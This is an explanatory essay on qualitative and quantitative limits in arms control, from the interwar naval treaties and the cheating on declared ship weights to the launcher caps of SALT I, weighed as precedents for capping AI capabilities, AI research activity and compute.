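# Qualitative and Quantitative Limits in Arms Control as Precedents for Caps on AI Research

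## What are qualitative and quantitative limits?

In arms control, states, usually rivals, agree to restrict their own weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control* (Miller, 2021), a Los Alamos National Laboratory briefing, uses Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's standard definition of arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. An arms control treaty can set qualitative limits, which restrict what a weapon may be, or quantitative limits, which restrict how many weapons a state may have. Governments have tried both for about a century, on battleships between the world wars and on nuclear missiles from the 1970s. Some people who want to slow AI research now propose both kinds of limit on AI and cite these treaties as a precedent. Others think AI differs too much from battleships and missiles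 for the treaties to be of much help.

### Each ship or the whole fleet

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers agreed that no capital ship (in practice, a battleship or battlecruiser) would carry a gun with a calibre above 16 inches. They also limited each power's replacement capital ships to a fixed total weight, which was 525,000 tons for the United States. Both rules appear in H.M. Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the official British printing.

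The gun rule is a qualitative limit because it applies to each ship separately, however many a navy has. The tonnage rule is a quantitative limit. It applies to the total tonnage of a navy's ships, so you can't tell whether the navy complies by looking at one ship.

The word "qualitative" is a little misleading here, since 16 inches is a number. The distinction depends on what the number applies to. The Washington powers also limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons, so they used tons for both a qualitative limit on the ship and a quantitative limit on the fleet. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements between the wars, makes the same distinction. It classes ratios and total tonnages as quantitative limits, and restrictions on the tonnage and guns of individual ships, which the London treaty of 1936 emphasised, as qualitative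 limits. Other definitions differ mostly in wording. Miller contrasts number with "character or function", while the historian Richard Dean Burns, in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, contrasts the number of weapons with their design.

Negotiators often combine the two kinds of limit because a cap on total tonnage alone would let a navy use its whole allowance on a few giant ships, and a cap on ship size alone would let it build as many ships as it could pay for. Together the caps also imply a rough number of ships, since 525,000 tons allows fifteen ships of 35,000 tons each.

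A complete ban counts as a qualitative limit, even though it also sets a numerical ceiling of zero. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined these missiles by a characteristic, their range, and even one missile with that range broke the rule.

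Some arms control agreements set neither qualitative nor quantitative limits. Greece and Turkey had such different ships and coastlines that a fair ratio between their fleets was close to impossible to compute. Instead, in 1930 they promised to give each other six months' notice before ordering or laying down a new warship.

### The parts of a limit

A limit of either kind needs a definition of what it restricts, a unit, a ceiling and a way to check compliance. Many limits also need a counting rule. Public debate focuses mostly on the ceiling, but the limit's effectiveness often depends on the other parts.

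The Washington limit on fleet tonnage, for example, applied to capital ships. For new construction, the treaty defined a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. A cruiser just under both thresholds did not count towards the total. The unit was the ton of standard displacement, which was the weight of the ship fully equipped but without fuel or reserve feed water (spare water for its boilers). Without an agreed unit, two navies could have reported different figures for identical ships.

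Negotiators sometimes have to construct the unit that a limit counts. For a later treaty, diplomats wanted to cap the size of armies, some made up of long-serving professionals and others of conscripts who went home after a few months. They decided to add up all the days of duty that an army's soldiers performed in a year and divide by the number of days in the year, so two conscripts who each served for half the year counted as one soldier.

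A counting rule assigns an agreed number to an object whose contents outsiders cannot see. Counting rules became important with nuclear missiles, because one missile can carry several warheads hidden under its nose cone. In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to cap the warheads "attributed" to each side's deployed missiles and bombers at 6,000. They exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could visit at short notice to confirm that a missile held no more than its listed number.

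The last part is verification, the means of checking. The Washington powers agreed to tell one another when they laid the keel of a replacement ship and to give its standard displacement, length, beam and draught. A naval architect can estimate a hull's weight from its dimensions, so the figures provided some check on one another, but they all came from the state building the ship. Cold War negotiators worked to a more demanding standard. As Miller describes it, each party should be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and to deny the violator any benefit from it. This standard does not require checks to remove all doubt, which no system can do, but it does require negotiators to judge how large a violation would have to be to matter, and how quickly it would matter.

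### The disarmament conference of 1932–34

The two terms became common diplomatic language at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. A preparatory commission had spent years on a draft convention. In theory, the delegates only had to fill in the figures, according to a contemporary chronicler quoted in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies, 2004).

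The draft, which appears in the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), limited navies both quantitatively, with a total tonnage for each state, and qualitatively, with the Washington ceilings on the size and guns of each capital ship. For land weapons, the commission instead approved the principle of a cap on annual spending, by sixteen votes to three with six abstentions. It split nine to nine on a proposal to limit the weapons themselves.

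When the conference began, "qualitative disarmament" had a narrower meaning than "qualitative limit" has today. In *Reducing Offensive Capabilities*, Ter Borg (1992) traces the idea to two Englishmen around 1930: Lord Cecil, a leader of the peace movement, and the strategist Basil Liddell Hart. They reasoned that if states gave up the weapons best suited to attack, above all bombers and tanks, a lightning invasion would become impossible and everyone would be safer behind their defences. States would not have to agree on how large each army should be.

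In April 1932 the conference adopted two resolutions from Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary (reprinted in Hansard, 1932). One approved the principle of qualitative disarmament, defined as selecting certain classes of weapon for all states to give up or place under international control. The other gave technical commissions the task of identifying the weapons that were most offensive in character, most effective against national defence, or most threatening to civilians.

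The commissions could not agree on which weapons were offensive, and the League of Nations volume records their arguments over submarines at length. The American delegation argued that the submarine was offensive because no other naval weapon was so well suited to the secret preparation and sudden attack that aggressors rely on. France, Poland, Finland and several others considered it mainly defensive, and added that abolishing it would widen the gap between weak and strong navies. Japan argued that the submarine was defensive because it had to wait for an enemy ship to come close, and that weaker navies could not do without it.

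Attempts to compromise by distinguishing submarines by size were no more successful. The Soviet delegation thought the case against submarines applied particularly to those above 600 tons, while Spain set the threshold at 1,000. Portugal would have allowed 1,200 tons for coastal defence. Japan denied that size made any difference to a submarine's character, and wanted a maximum of at least 2,000 tons for its own submarines. China and Italy argued that the submarine was defensive as long as other navies had battleships, but would become offensive if the battleships disappeared. If that is right, whether a weapon is offensive depends on what weapons everyone else has, and changes when those weapons change.

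Delegations split in the same way over tanks and river gunboats. Some on the Land Commission wanted all tanks on the list, and others only the heaviest, from about 20 to 25 tons. One statement left every armoured vehicle below 70 tons off the list. Several delegations also doubted that a ban on light tanks would achieve much, because factories could convert tractors into similar vehicles, and Poland asked for controls on tractor factories to accompany any limit on tanks. Hungary called river gunboats above 250 tons offensive, while its neighbours Romania and Yugoslavia, together with Poland, called them defensive. The Naval Commission declined to give an opinion. *Disarmament Overtures*, by British Official Wireless, notes that the commission's report on the larger warships and submarines recorded only that the naval powers disagreed.

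More expertise probably would not have settled these questions. The delegates knew roughly what a submarine could do, but they disagreed about whether the world would be safer without it, and their answers tended to follow the needs of their own forces.

Later proposals relied more on limits that an inspector could measure, although President Hoover still called for abolishing "offensive" weapons in June 1932. The British draft convention of March 1933 limited mobile guns to a calibre of four inches and tanks to a weight of sixteen tons, along with a quantitative limit of 200,000 soldiers for most land armies. Germany withdrew for good that October, and the conference adjourned for the last time in June 1934.

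Scholars disagree about how much the definitions were to blame for the failure. Ter Borg puts much of the blame on them, and holds that military experts from the major powers rejected the distinction between offence and defence to save a handful of experimental tanks. Davies gives a mostly political explanation, in which France wanted security guarantees that Britain and the United States would not give, and Germany wanted equal rights. If Davies is right, a perfect definition of an offensive weapon would probably not have saved the conference. The problem of definition outlasted it, however, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that scholars still argue over whether weapons can be sorted into stabilising and destabilising ones. A qualitative limit in the broader modern sense does not require settling that question, because parties can agree to cap gun calibre at 16 inches without agreeing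 on what the guns are for.

### Training, running and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets those numbers. Software gives the model examples or tasks, measures how well it does, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running a model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. A developer can run many copies of one model at once, and each copy occupies hardware while it works.

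Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips. Since chips differ in speed, a common unit is the H100-equivalent, which is hardware as powerful as one Nvidia H100 chip. With a given method, more training compute generally produces a more capable model. More compute for running the model allows more copies to run, or each copy to work longer on a problem.

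AI research is the work of improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into coming up with ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analysing the results. AI systems can take over some of this work, such as suggesting hypotheses, or handle every stage as teams of artificial researchers. Programming was the most automated part when the paper appeared, with AI already generating half of Google's new code. Chan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

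Advocates of limits could aim at three different points in this process:

- A capability cap would restrict what an AI system may be able to do, here chiefly how well it can do AI research.
- A research activity cap would restrict how much AI research, or which kinds of it, people or AI systems may carry out.
- A compute cap would restrict the computing power that goes into one training run, or the total available for AI research.

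Compute already has a unit of measurement, but the other two caps would need one. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track measures such as researcher headcount, how researchers spend their time, and performance on tests of AI research skill. They propose these only as measurements, and warn that no single one tracks automation perfectly. A treaty would have to turn measures like these into a limit that rival states trust.

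The choice between the caps matters because hardware is only one source of progress. If governments froze the world's stock of AI chips, researchers could still find better training methods, which yield the same capability from less compute. This is usually called algorithmic progress. Better methods can also reduce the compute needed to run a model, so that the same chips support more copies of it. If those copies are themselves doing AI research, they can improve the software without any new chips, and the better software yields more capable AI systems that can find further improvements.

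Chan and colleagues consider at least some speed-up plausible, but they say that evidence for the stronger scenarios is limited and that a lack of compute could slow progress. New ideas need to be tested in experiments, which use chips. If a shortage of chips would severely hold back research, a compute cap would slow the search for better methods as well as the training of larger models. If researchers, human or artificial, can learn most of what they need from small experiments, capabilities could keep rising under a fixed hardware cap, and governments that wanted to stop the rise would need to limit the capabilities or the research directly.

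## What happened to the naval limits on guns, ship size and fleet tonnage?

The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, and it was in force from August 1923 to the end of 1936. The same powers added to it in London in 1930, and three of them signed a replacement there in 1936. The limits on fleet tonnage ended in 1936 because Japan would no longer accept a smaller total than the United States or Britain had. The limits on each ship's size and guns lasted until the Second World War, although by then several navies had secretly broken the size limit and the remaining parties had openly raised it.

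### Dividing up a total

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by offering to give up 30 American capital ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain and Japan also made large cuts. According to Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), the United States finally gave up 771,000 tons, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

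The powers then set limits for the future. The totals below come from the American government's printing of the treaty, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States. The third column shows each capital ship total divided by 35,000 tons, the maximum for one ship.

| Power | Capital ship total (tons) | Ships of maximum size | Aircraft carrier total (tons) |
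|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The capital ship totals did not fix the number of ships, although each divides exactly by 35,000. A navy could have more ships if it built smaller ones. In a reservation, which ibiblio reproduces, Italy explicitly kept the right to divide its tonnage as it liked as long as no ship exceeded 35,000 tons. It could have built seven ships of 25,000 tons, for instance, but not three of 58,000, which the total alone would have allowed. The 16-inch limit on guns kept navies from competing to fit ever larger guns into a 35,000-ton hull.

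These totals applied to replacement ships, and few ships were due for replacement in the 1920s. For the first decade the powers relied mostly on simpler lists of the existing ships each navy could keep. Britain could keep 22, the United States 18 and Japan 10. One of the British ships, HMS *Hood*, weighed 41,200 tons, well above the new limit. With a few exceptions, the powers agreed to lay down no capital ships for ten years, and after that to replace a ship only when it was 20 years old.

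The limits were also meant to stop navies from turning old ships into better ones. They barred most changes to the guns and side armour of listed ships, and allowed each ship at most 3,000 tons of extra protection against aircraft and submarines. The scrapping rules even required navies to remove range-finders and wireless sets. The list of named ships needed very little verification, because battleships are hard to hide and every navy knew the names, but checking the weight of a new ship was much harder.

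### How to weigh a ship

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything on board, so it changes whenever the crew loads fuel, shells or food. The naval reference site NavWeaps lists four displacements for the German battleship *Bismarck*, from 41,673 tons in standard condition to 50,129 tons with a full battle load.

In 1922, navies measured their ships in different ways from one another. The negotiators let completed ships keep their existing ratings under each country's "national system of measurement" and applied a new unit, standard displacement, to ships completed later. They also had to specify a ton of 2,240 pounds, because France and Italy used metric tons, and 35,000 of the treaty's tons equal 35,560 metric tons.

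Standard displacement excluded fuel, so a navy that had to cross the Pacific could carry a great deal of oil without using up its allowance. But no ship goes to sea without fuel, so a foreign observer never saw a ship at its standard displacement. The observer had to estimate the ship's weight that day and subtract an estimate of the fuel and water aboard. The powers gave nobody the right to board and check, so they relied on the figures each navy reported when it laid a ship's keel and when it completed the ship.

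### The race in cruisers

The Washington powers limited warships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not cap their total tonnage, so a navy could build as many as it could afford. Cruisers built up to the limit became known as treaty cruisers, and navies began competing to build them almost at once.

By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, against 155,000 for the United States, according to a 1991 article by Major Jon T. Hoffman defending the naval treaties. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022), which is more critical, cites two naval historians. Sadao Asada wrote that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships, and Stephen Roskill concluded that the conference had in effect ensured that cruisers would become larger and more heavily armed. The 10,000-ton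 limit probably encouraged this, since an admiral who ordered an 8,000-ton cruiser could expect it to face 10,000-ton ones.

Costlow takes the cruiser race as evidence that arms control merely shifts competition elsewhere. Hoffman draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the trouble came from leaving some ships without a limit on total tonnage. The two views are compatible, because competition did shift, and it went to the largest class of ship that had a qualitative limit but no quantitative one.

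The three largest naval powers tried to agree on cruiser totals at Geneva in 1927 and failed. *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, reports that the United States wanted a limit of about 250,000 tons, enough for 25 cruisers of the maximum size. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes, and proposed that most of them be smaller ships of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Seventy ships of that size would total 525,000 tons. Japan mainly wanted a better ratio than the 60 per cent it had accepted at Washington. The United States and Britain both favoured limits, but no single tonnage figure suited both the few large cruisers the Americans wanted and the many small ones the British wanted.

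The powers solved this at London in 1930 by dividing cruisers into heavy and light according to their guns. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, set the boundary at 6.1 inches. It allowed the United States eighteen heavy cruisers, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. Britain received the largest light cruiser allowance, at 192,200 tons, against 143,500 for the United States and 100,450 for Japan.

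The negotiators even agreed an exchange rate between the categories. For each of its last three heavy cruisers, the United States could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers instead. If it exchanged all three, it would have fifteen heavy cruisers and about 189,000 tons of light ones, matching Britain in the first category and nearly matching it in the second.

The 1930 treaty also closed a gap in the Washington definition of an aircraft carrier, which covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards the carrier total. The new definition included carriers of any size. The three largest navies set totals for destroyers and submarines as well. All five powers extended the halt in battleship building to 1936, except that France and Italy could still build some tonnage they had not yet used. Britain agreed to dispose of five more capital ships, the United States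 three and Japan one. This left them with fifteen, fifteen and nine, which equal their Washington totals divided by 35,000 tons.

France and Italy refused to accept the new totals for smaller ships, so the other three powers adopted an escalator clause to protect themselves against a building programme by a navy not bound by them. If a party judged that such a programme materially affected its security, it could build more ships after announcing how much extra tonnage it needed and why. The other two could then increase their own totals in proportion. The clause let a party respond to a threat without leaving the treaty, but each party decided for itself whether the threat was serious enough.

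### Declared and actual weights

Several navies understated the weight of their ships. The table gives standard displacement in tons.

| Ship | Type | Declared | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia* (Italy) | Heavy cruiser | 10,000 | 11,683 |
| *Mogami* (Japan) | Light cruiser | 8,500 | Estimates from about 11,500 to 14,000 |
| *Scharnhorst* (Germany) | Battleship | 26,000 | 31,300 |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | Battleship | 35,000 | 41,700 |
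| *Littorio* (Italy) | Battleship | 35,000 | More than 40,000 |

Most of these ships were between 15 and 20 per cent heavier than their owners declared. The *Gorizia* figure comes from Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. The *Littorio* looked suspect only in hindsight. Papers Past's *Sea Terror*, a newspaper item from October 1934, just before construction began, repeated a report from *The Times* that the ship and its sister would reach the treaty maximum of 35,000 tons.

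The American navy stretched the rules too. Hoffman notes that the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each exceeded their 33,000-ton limit by 3,000 tons. The Washington powers had set that limit as a special exception for carriers converted from unfinished capital ships. The excess equals the 3,000 tons allowed for adding protection to existing ships, although these two were still under construction in 1922.

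Germany left the best record of how a navy falsified a declaration. It had not signed the Washington treaty, but it accepted the same limits on ship size through agreements with Britain in 1935 and 1937. In February 1938 an officer in the naval high command listed the true figures for Germany's battleships beside those it had given the British. Prosecutors later used the list at Nuremberg, and it survives in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938).

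Germany reported the length and beam of its ships correctly, but its navy falsified their weight and draught, the depth of the hull below the water. The notification that Germany gave the Admiralty in November 1935, which appears in Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025), gives the *Scharnhorst* a length of 226 metres and a beam of 30 metres, the same as the secret list. An observer with a good photograph could have measured both dimensions.

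Germany had to falsify the *Bismarck*'s draught because a naval architect could have used the true figure to expose the ship's real weight. A box with the ship's true length, beam and draught (241 by 36 by 8.69 metres) has a volume of about 75,400 cubic metres. At its true weight of 41,700 tons, the ship displaced about 41,300 cubic metres of sea water, so the hull filled 55 per cent of the box. With the true draught and the false weight of 35,000 tons, the hull would have appeared to fill only 46 per cent, which might have raised questions. The false draught of 7.90 metres brought the figure up to 51 per cent, closer to the true 55.

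Erich Raeder, the former commander of the German navy, admitted the violation at his trial, according to the Battleship Bismarck Website's transcript, *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946). He said that inexperienced designers had kept adding internal walls to make the ships harder to sink, and that the navy had reported only the original design. When asked why he had not notified Britain of the increase, Raeder said he could not tell the prosecutor why.

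The 1938 list makes this explanation hard to believe, because it also covers a larger battleship that existed only as a plan. The ship's true weight was 56,200 tons, and the navy was considering three false weights for it, 46,850, 45,000 and 43,000 tons, each with a shallower false draught to match. Changes during construction cannot account for figures that the navy prepared before construction began. The officer who drew up the list explained that he did not want Germany to announce a larger ship than Britain, Russia or Japan, because others might then blame Germany for an arms race.

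Germany still seems to have kept to its quantitative limit. The 1935 agreement allowed it 35 per cent of Britain's tonnage, or 183,750 tons of capital ships. Raeder's lawyer calculated that about 149,750 tons remained after counting three older armoured ships. The true weights of the two *Scharnhorst*-class and two *Bismarck*-class ships add up to 146,000 tons, just under the remaining allowance. The *Scharnhorst*, at 31,300 tons, was also within the size limit and would have been legal if Germany had declared that weight.

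A limit on total tonnage depends on accurate weights for each ship, and in Japan's case the false weights did affect the total. Under the 1930 treaty Japan had 50,955 tons left for light cruisers, according to the warship site Navypedia, and its naval staff decided the best use of this was four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. At the maximum size of 10,000 tons it could have built only five. Hoffman estimates that Japan understated its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons each, and maintains that this did not give it more ships than the treaty allowed. But Japan may have gained one large cruiser by counting ships of 10,000 tons or more as 8,500.

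Japan's rivals had trouble working out the real tonnage of the Mogami-class cruisers even during the war. *Mogami Class* (1942), a recognition sheet from the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence, gives both the official 8,500 tons and an estimate of 14,000, which is probably too high if Hoffman is right.

British officials suspected Germany of cheating before the war. *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (Maiolo, 1996) studies the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the subject. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, the democracies needed solid evidence to make so serious a charge, and they had none.

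The limits on guns held up better. Calibre is the width of the barrel, which does not change when a ship takes on fuel, and guns sit on deck where an attaché or a photographer can see them. None of the ships in the table broke a calibre limit while that limit applied to its owner. However, a navy could respect the limit and still build a ship that was ready for larger guns. Japan designed the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, which made the ships light cruisers. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced these guns, and by 1942 the ships carried ten 8-inch guns in twin turrets.

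This record doesn't prove that calibre was easy to verify, because most navies had little desire for guns above 16 inches. Japan did, and later put 18-inch guns on the battleship *Yamato*. It gave the guns an official name that implied 16 inches and kept foreigners away from the ship, and American intelligence learned the true calibre only after the war. Calibre was easier to check than weight when foreigners could see a ship at close range, but it may have been almost as hard when they couldn't.

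### Japan's exit

Any one of the five powers could end the Washington treaty for all of them on or after 31 December 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending it on the earliest possible date. Cordell Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. The 1930 treaty was also due to expire on 31 December 1936. Japan's departure, which some opponents of AI agreements now cite, was therefore legal.

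In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan's ambassador explained to the American government that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish "aggressive" warships, or limit them as far as possible. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed.

The ratio had caused resentment from the start. Naval Gazing notes that Japanese planners believed they needed 70 per cent of an opponent's strength to win in their home waters. Japan had settled for 60 because it could not have won a building race against the United States. Costlow quotes navy officials in Tokyo, who advised during the conference that 70 per cent was essential but that the success of the talks was even more so. But Admiral Katō Kanji reportedly shouted with tears in his eyes that for him war with America had begun that day.

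Quantitative limits required the powers to agree on how much tonnage each deserved, and Japan had to accept a smaller total than two of its rivals. The qualitative limits avoided this dispute because the maximum of 35,000 tons per ship and 16-inch guns was the same for everyone. This is probably the main reason the limits on total tonnage ended first. Verification had little to do with it, because Japan objected to the totals themselves and did not accuse anyone of exceeding them.

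When the naval powers met again in London in December 1935, Japan proposed abolishing battleships and aircraft carriers, on the grounds that they were offensive weapons, and giving each power equal numbers of everything else. The United States and Britain refused to change the existing ratio between the fleets, and the Japanese delegation left in January 1936. Without Japan, the others did not want to restrict their own fleets, so they gave up on limiting total tonnage.

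### Limits without totals

In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a treaty that limited the type and size of ships they could build, but not the number. The text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, kept the maximum of 35,000 tons for capital ships and reduced the maximum for aircraft carriers to 23,000 tons. The parties also agreed to build no more heavy cruisers, and no light cruisers above 8,000 tons, before 1943.

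A navy could have evaded the new cruiser limit by building a ship of, say, 12,000 tons with 8-inch guns and calling it a small battleship. To prevent this, the negotiators, who had learned from the treaty cruisers, banned new capital ships of the ordinary kind below 17,500 tons and any capital ship with main guns smaller than 10 inches. This left a wide gap in size between the largest cruiser and the smallest battleship.

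The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 replaced the limits on total tonnage with advance notification. Each party had to announce its annual building programme within the first four months of the year. It also had to give the others each ship's displacement, dimensions, designed speed, engine power and guns at least four months before laying the keel. If it made an important change to the design during that time, the four months started again. Under the Washington treaty, the parties had reported a ship only when construction started. The new rule gave the other parties time to respond with designs of their own, though they still had to take the figures on trust.

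The treaty lowered the maximum calibre from 16 inches to 14. Britain had asked for the reduction because, according to Naval Gazing, it did not believe that anyone could build a balanced 35,000-ton ship with 16-inch guns and the speed that navies now wanted. A larger gun needs a heavier turret, which leaves less weight for armour and engines. The signatories did not want to face 16-inch ships with 14-inch ones, so they agreed that the limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not accepted 14 by the time the treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan and Italy did not accept, so the limit returned to 16 inches.

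Britain could not take full advantage of the change because it had already designed the *King George V* class around the 14-inch limit, which Japan and Italy never accepted. A new design would have delayed the ships by about eighteen months. The United States had also designed its *North Carolina* class for 14-inch guns, but with the option of switching to 16-inch guns, which it did. The ships' armour was still designed to stop 14-inch shells.

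The 1936 treaty had a broader escalator clause than the 1930 treaty. If a country outside the treaty built or authorised a capital ship, carrier or submarine above the limits, any party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required. That party had to notify the others, explain its reasons and consult them for three months to keep the departure as small as possible.

The United States invoked the escalator clause in the spring of 1938, after Japan had refused to disclose what it was building. But France intended to stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that figure, according to a news report in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. Germany and Italy were already exceeding it with the *Bismarck* and the *Littorio*. France did not know the ships' true weights, and an escalator clause protects the parties only against violations they can detect.

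Duff Cooper, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that a protocol signed on 30 June had raised the maximum size of a battleship to 45,000 tons and left the limit on gun calibre at 16 inches (Hansard, 1938). Britain had wanted a lower tonnage limit, but this was the lowest the other signatories would accept. Britain announced that it would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present and hoped the other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain that day. Italy joined in December, according to the official record, UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

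The new limit was above the *Bismarck*'s true weight, and Raeder's lawyer argued in 1946 that this had settled the matter. But Germany had made its false declaration two years before the new limit, so the limit does not excuse it. Japanese naval circles warned that the American decision would force Japan to build larger ships, although Japan had already laid down the *Yamato* in 1937.

The treaty was supposed to run until the end of 1942, but the parties could suspend it in wartime, and the outbreak of war in September 1939 ended it in practice. In Article 29, the parties had declared that none of its provisions would set a precedent for later treaties.

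### Did the treaties help?

Supporters of the naval treaties credit them with stopping an expensive race to build battleships. No signatory completed a new capital ship in the early 1930s, and the United States, Britain and Japan gave up almost 1.8 million tons of ships they had built, started or planned. As far as anyone has shown, the powers also kept to the limits on total fleet tonnage while these applied, apart from the tonnage they hid by understating their ships' weight.

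The savings from this are harder to estimate, because the governments wanted to cut spending anyway. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to assume no great war for ten years. The US Congress had slowed its own building programme before the conference. The Japanese navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, privately said that there was no chance of completing Japan's planned fleet and that he wanted an opportunity to scrap it. Costlow concludes from this that arms control mostly ratifies what states have already decided. That seems right for 1922, but it leaves out the benefit that each government could cut its navy knowing that its rivals had promised to do the same.

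A more serious criticism is that the treaties held back the countries that honoured them and so helped the ones that went to war. Costlow argues that Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next treaty might abolish, and that the expectation of further agreements discouraged the British Admiralty from asking for more carriers. He cites the historian John Mauer, who holds that the slow start of American and British rearmament gave Japan a reason to attack in 1941, before the two could catch up. A Japanese government document from September 1941 does warn that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn.

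Hoffman replies that the American navy was small because Congress would not pay for a larger one. Between 1923 and 1932 Congress authorised one carrier, 22 other surface ships and six submarines, fewer than the treaties allowed. In 1936 the United States was still more than 50,000 tons below its carrier limit, while Japan had built 79,000 of its permitted 81,000 tons. A ceiling restrains only a state that would otherwise exceed it, and on these figures the carrier ceiling restrained Japan. Hoffman also estimates that without any treaty Japan would have had 55 per cent of American capital ship strength, not much less than the 60 per cent it was allowed.

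Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, likewise blamed Congress and the President for the shortage of ships, in a memoir that Krepon quotes. Stimson was defending his own treaty, but his account fits the building plans of 1936, under which the United States would not reach its permitted strength until 1942. Costlow's argument about expectations could still be correct, since a government that hopes for another treaty may build less than the current one permits. But nobody can measure how much of Congress's reluctance came from that hope rather than from isolationism and the Depression.

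The treaties had one large unplanned benefit. Hoffman found that the American, British and Japanese navies would all have preferred to spend more on battleships, and that the halt in building them pushed money towards aircraft carriers, which turned out to matter more. The carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* existed only because the treaty let the United States convert two battlecruisers it would otherwise have had to scrap. Navies tended to build whatever the treaty still allowed, which had also produced the cruiser race.

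Cheating on weight brought smaller gains than the critics suggest. Hoffman finds no sign that the extra tonnage of Japan's cruisers decided any battle, and attributes Japan's early victories to better tactics, training and weapons. Naval Gazing adds that the limits still constrained navies that cheated. A navy could pass off a 12,000-ton cruiser as a 10,000-ton one, but not a 20,000-ton ship with 10-inch guns.

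Japan gained more by leaving the naval treaties than by cheating on them. As Hoffman points out, the *Yamato*, which weighed about 72,000 tons fully loaded, did not violate the treaties, though critics often cite it as the worst violation. Japan began the design in 1934, the year it gave notice that it would leave, and laid the keel in 1937, when it had no treaty obligations left. By then the United States was no longer bound by the fleet totals either, and the 1936 treaty let it exceed the size limit in response, but it chose battleships that could still fit through the Panama Canal.

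## Why did SALT I cap launchers but not multiple warheads?

When the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit nuclear missiles, in 1972, they capped the number of launchers, meaning the silos, submarine tubes or vehicles that fire missiles. They did not limit the number of warheads per missile, although the Americans had already begun to put several on each. They left warheads out mainly because the American government wanted to keep its new weapon, and only partly because a ban was hard to check. Launchers were a sensible unit because satellites could count them. The naval powers had to take one another's word for the weight of a ship, but by the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's territory from space.

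### What a satellite could count

Each superpower kept most of its long-range missiles in fixed launchers, the underground silos, or in launch tubes on submarines. Silos are large and stay in place, and submarines take a long time to build in a shipyard, but a satellite photograph may not show a missile stored in a warehouse or the warheads under its nose cone. By 1968, American officials had chosen to limit launchers with this in mind. Gerard Smith's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), a study of negotiating options from the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, records that they had told the Soviets an agreement would apply to launchers rather than missiles, to simplify verification.

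Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the five-year Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Together with a treaty on missile defences, it is known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The agreement forbade both sides to start building fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). It gives no figure for these launchers, so the ceiling was whatever each side already had or was building, and published counts differ slightly. The land-based figures below come from Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016). Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020) gives 1,056 American and 1,618 Soviet launchers.

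| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Launchers on submarines, with replacements | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

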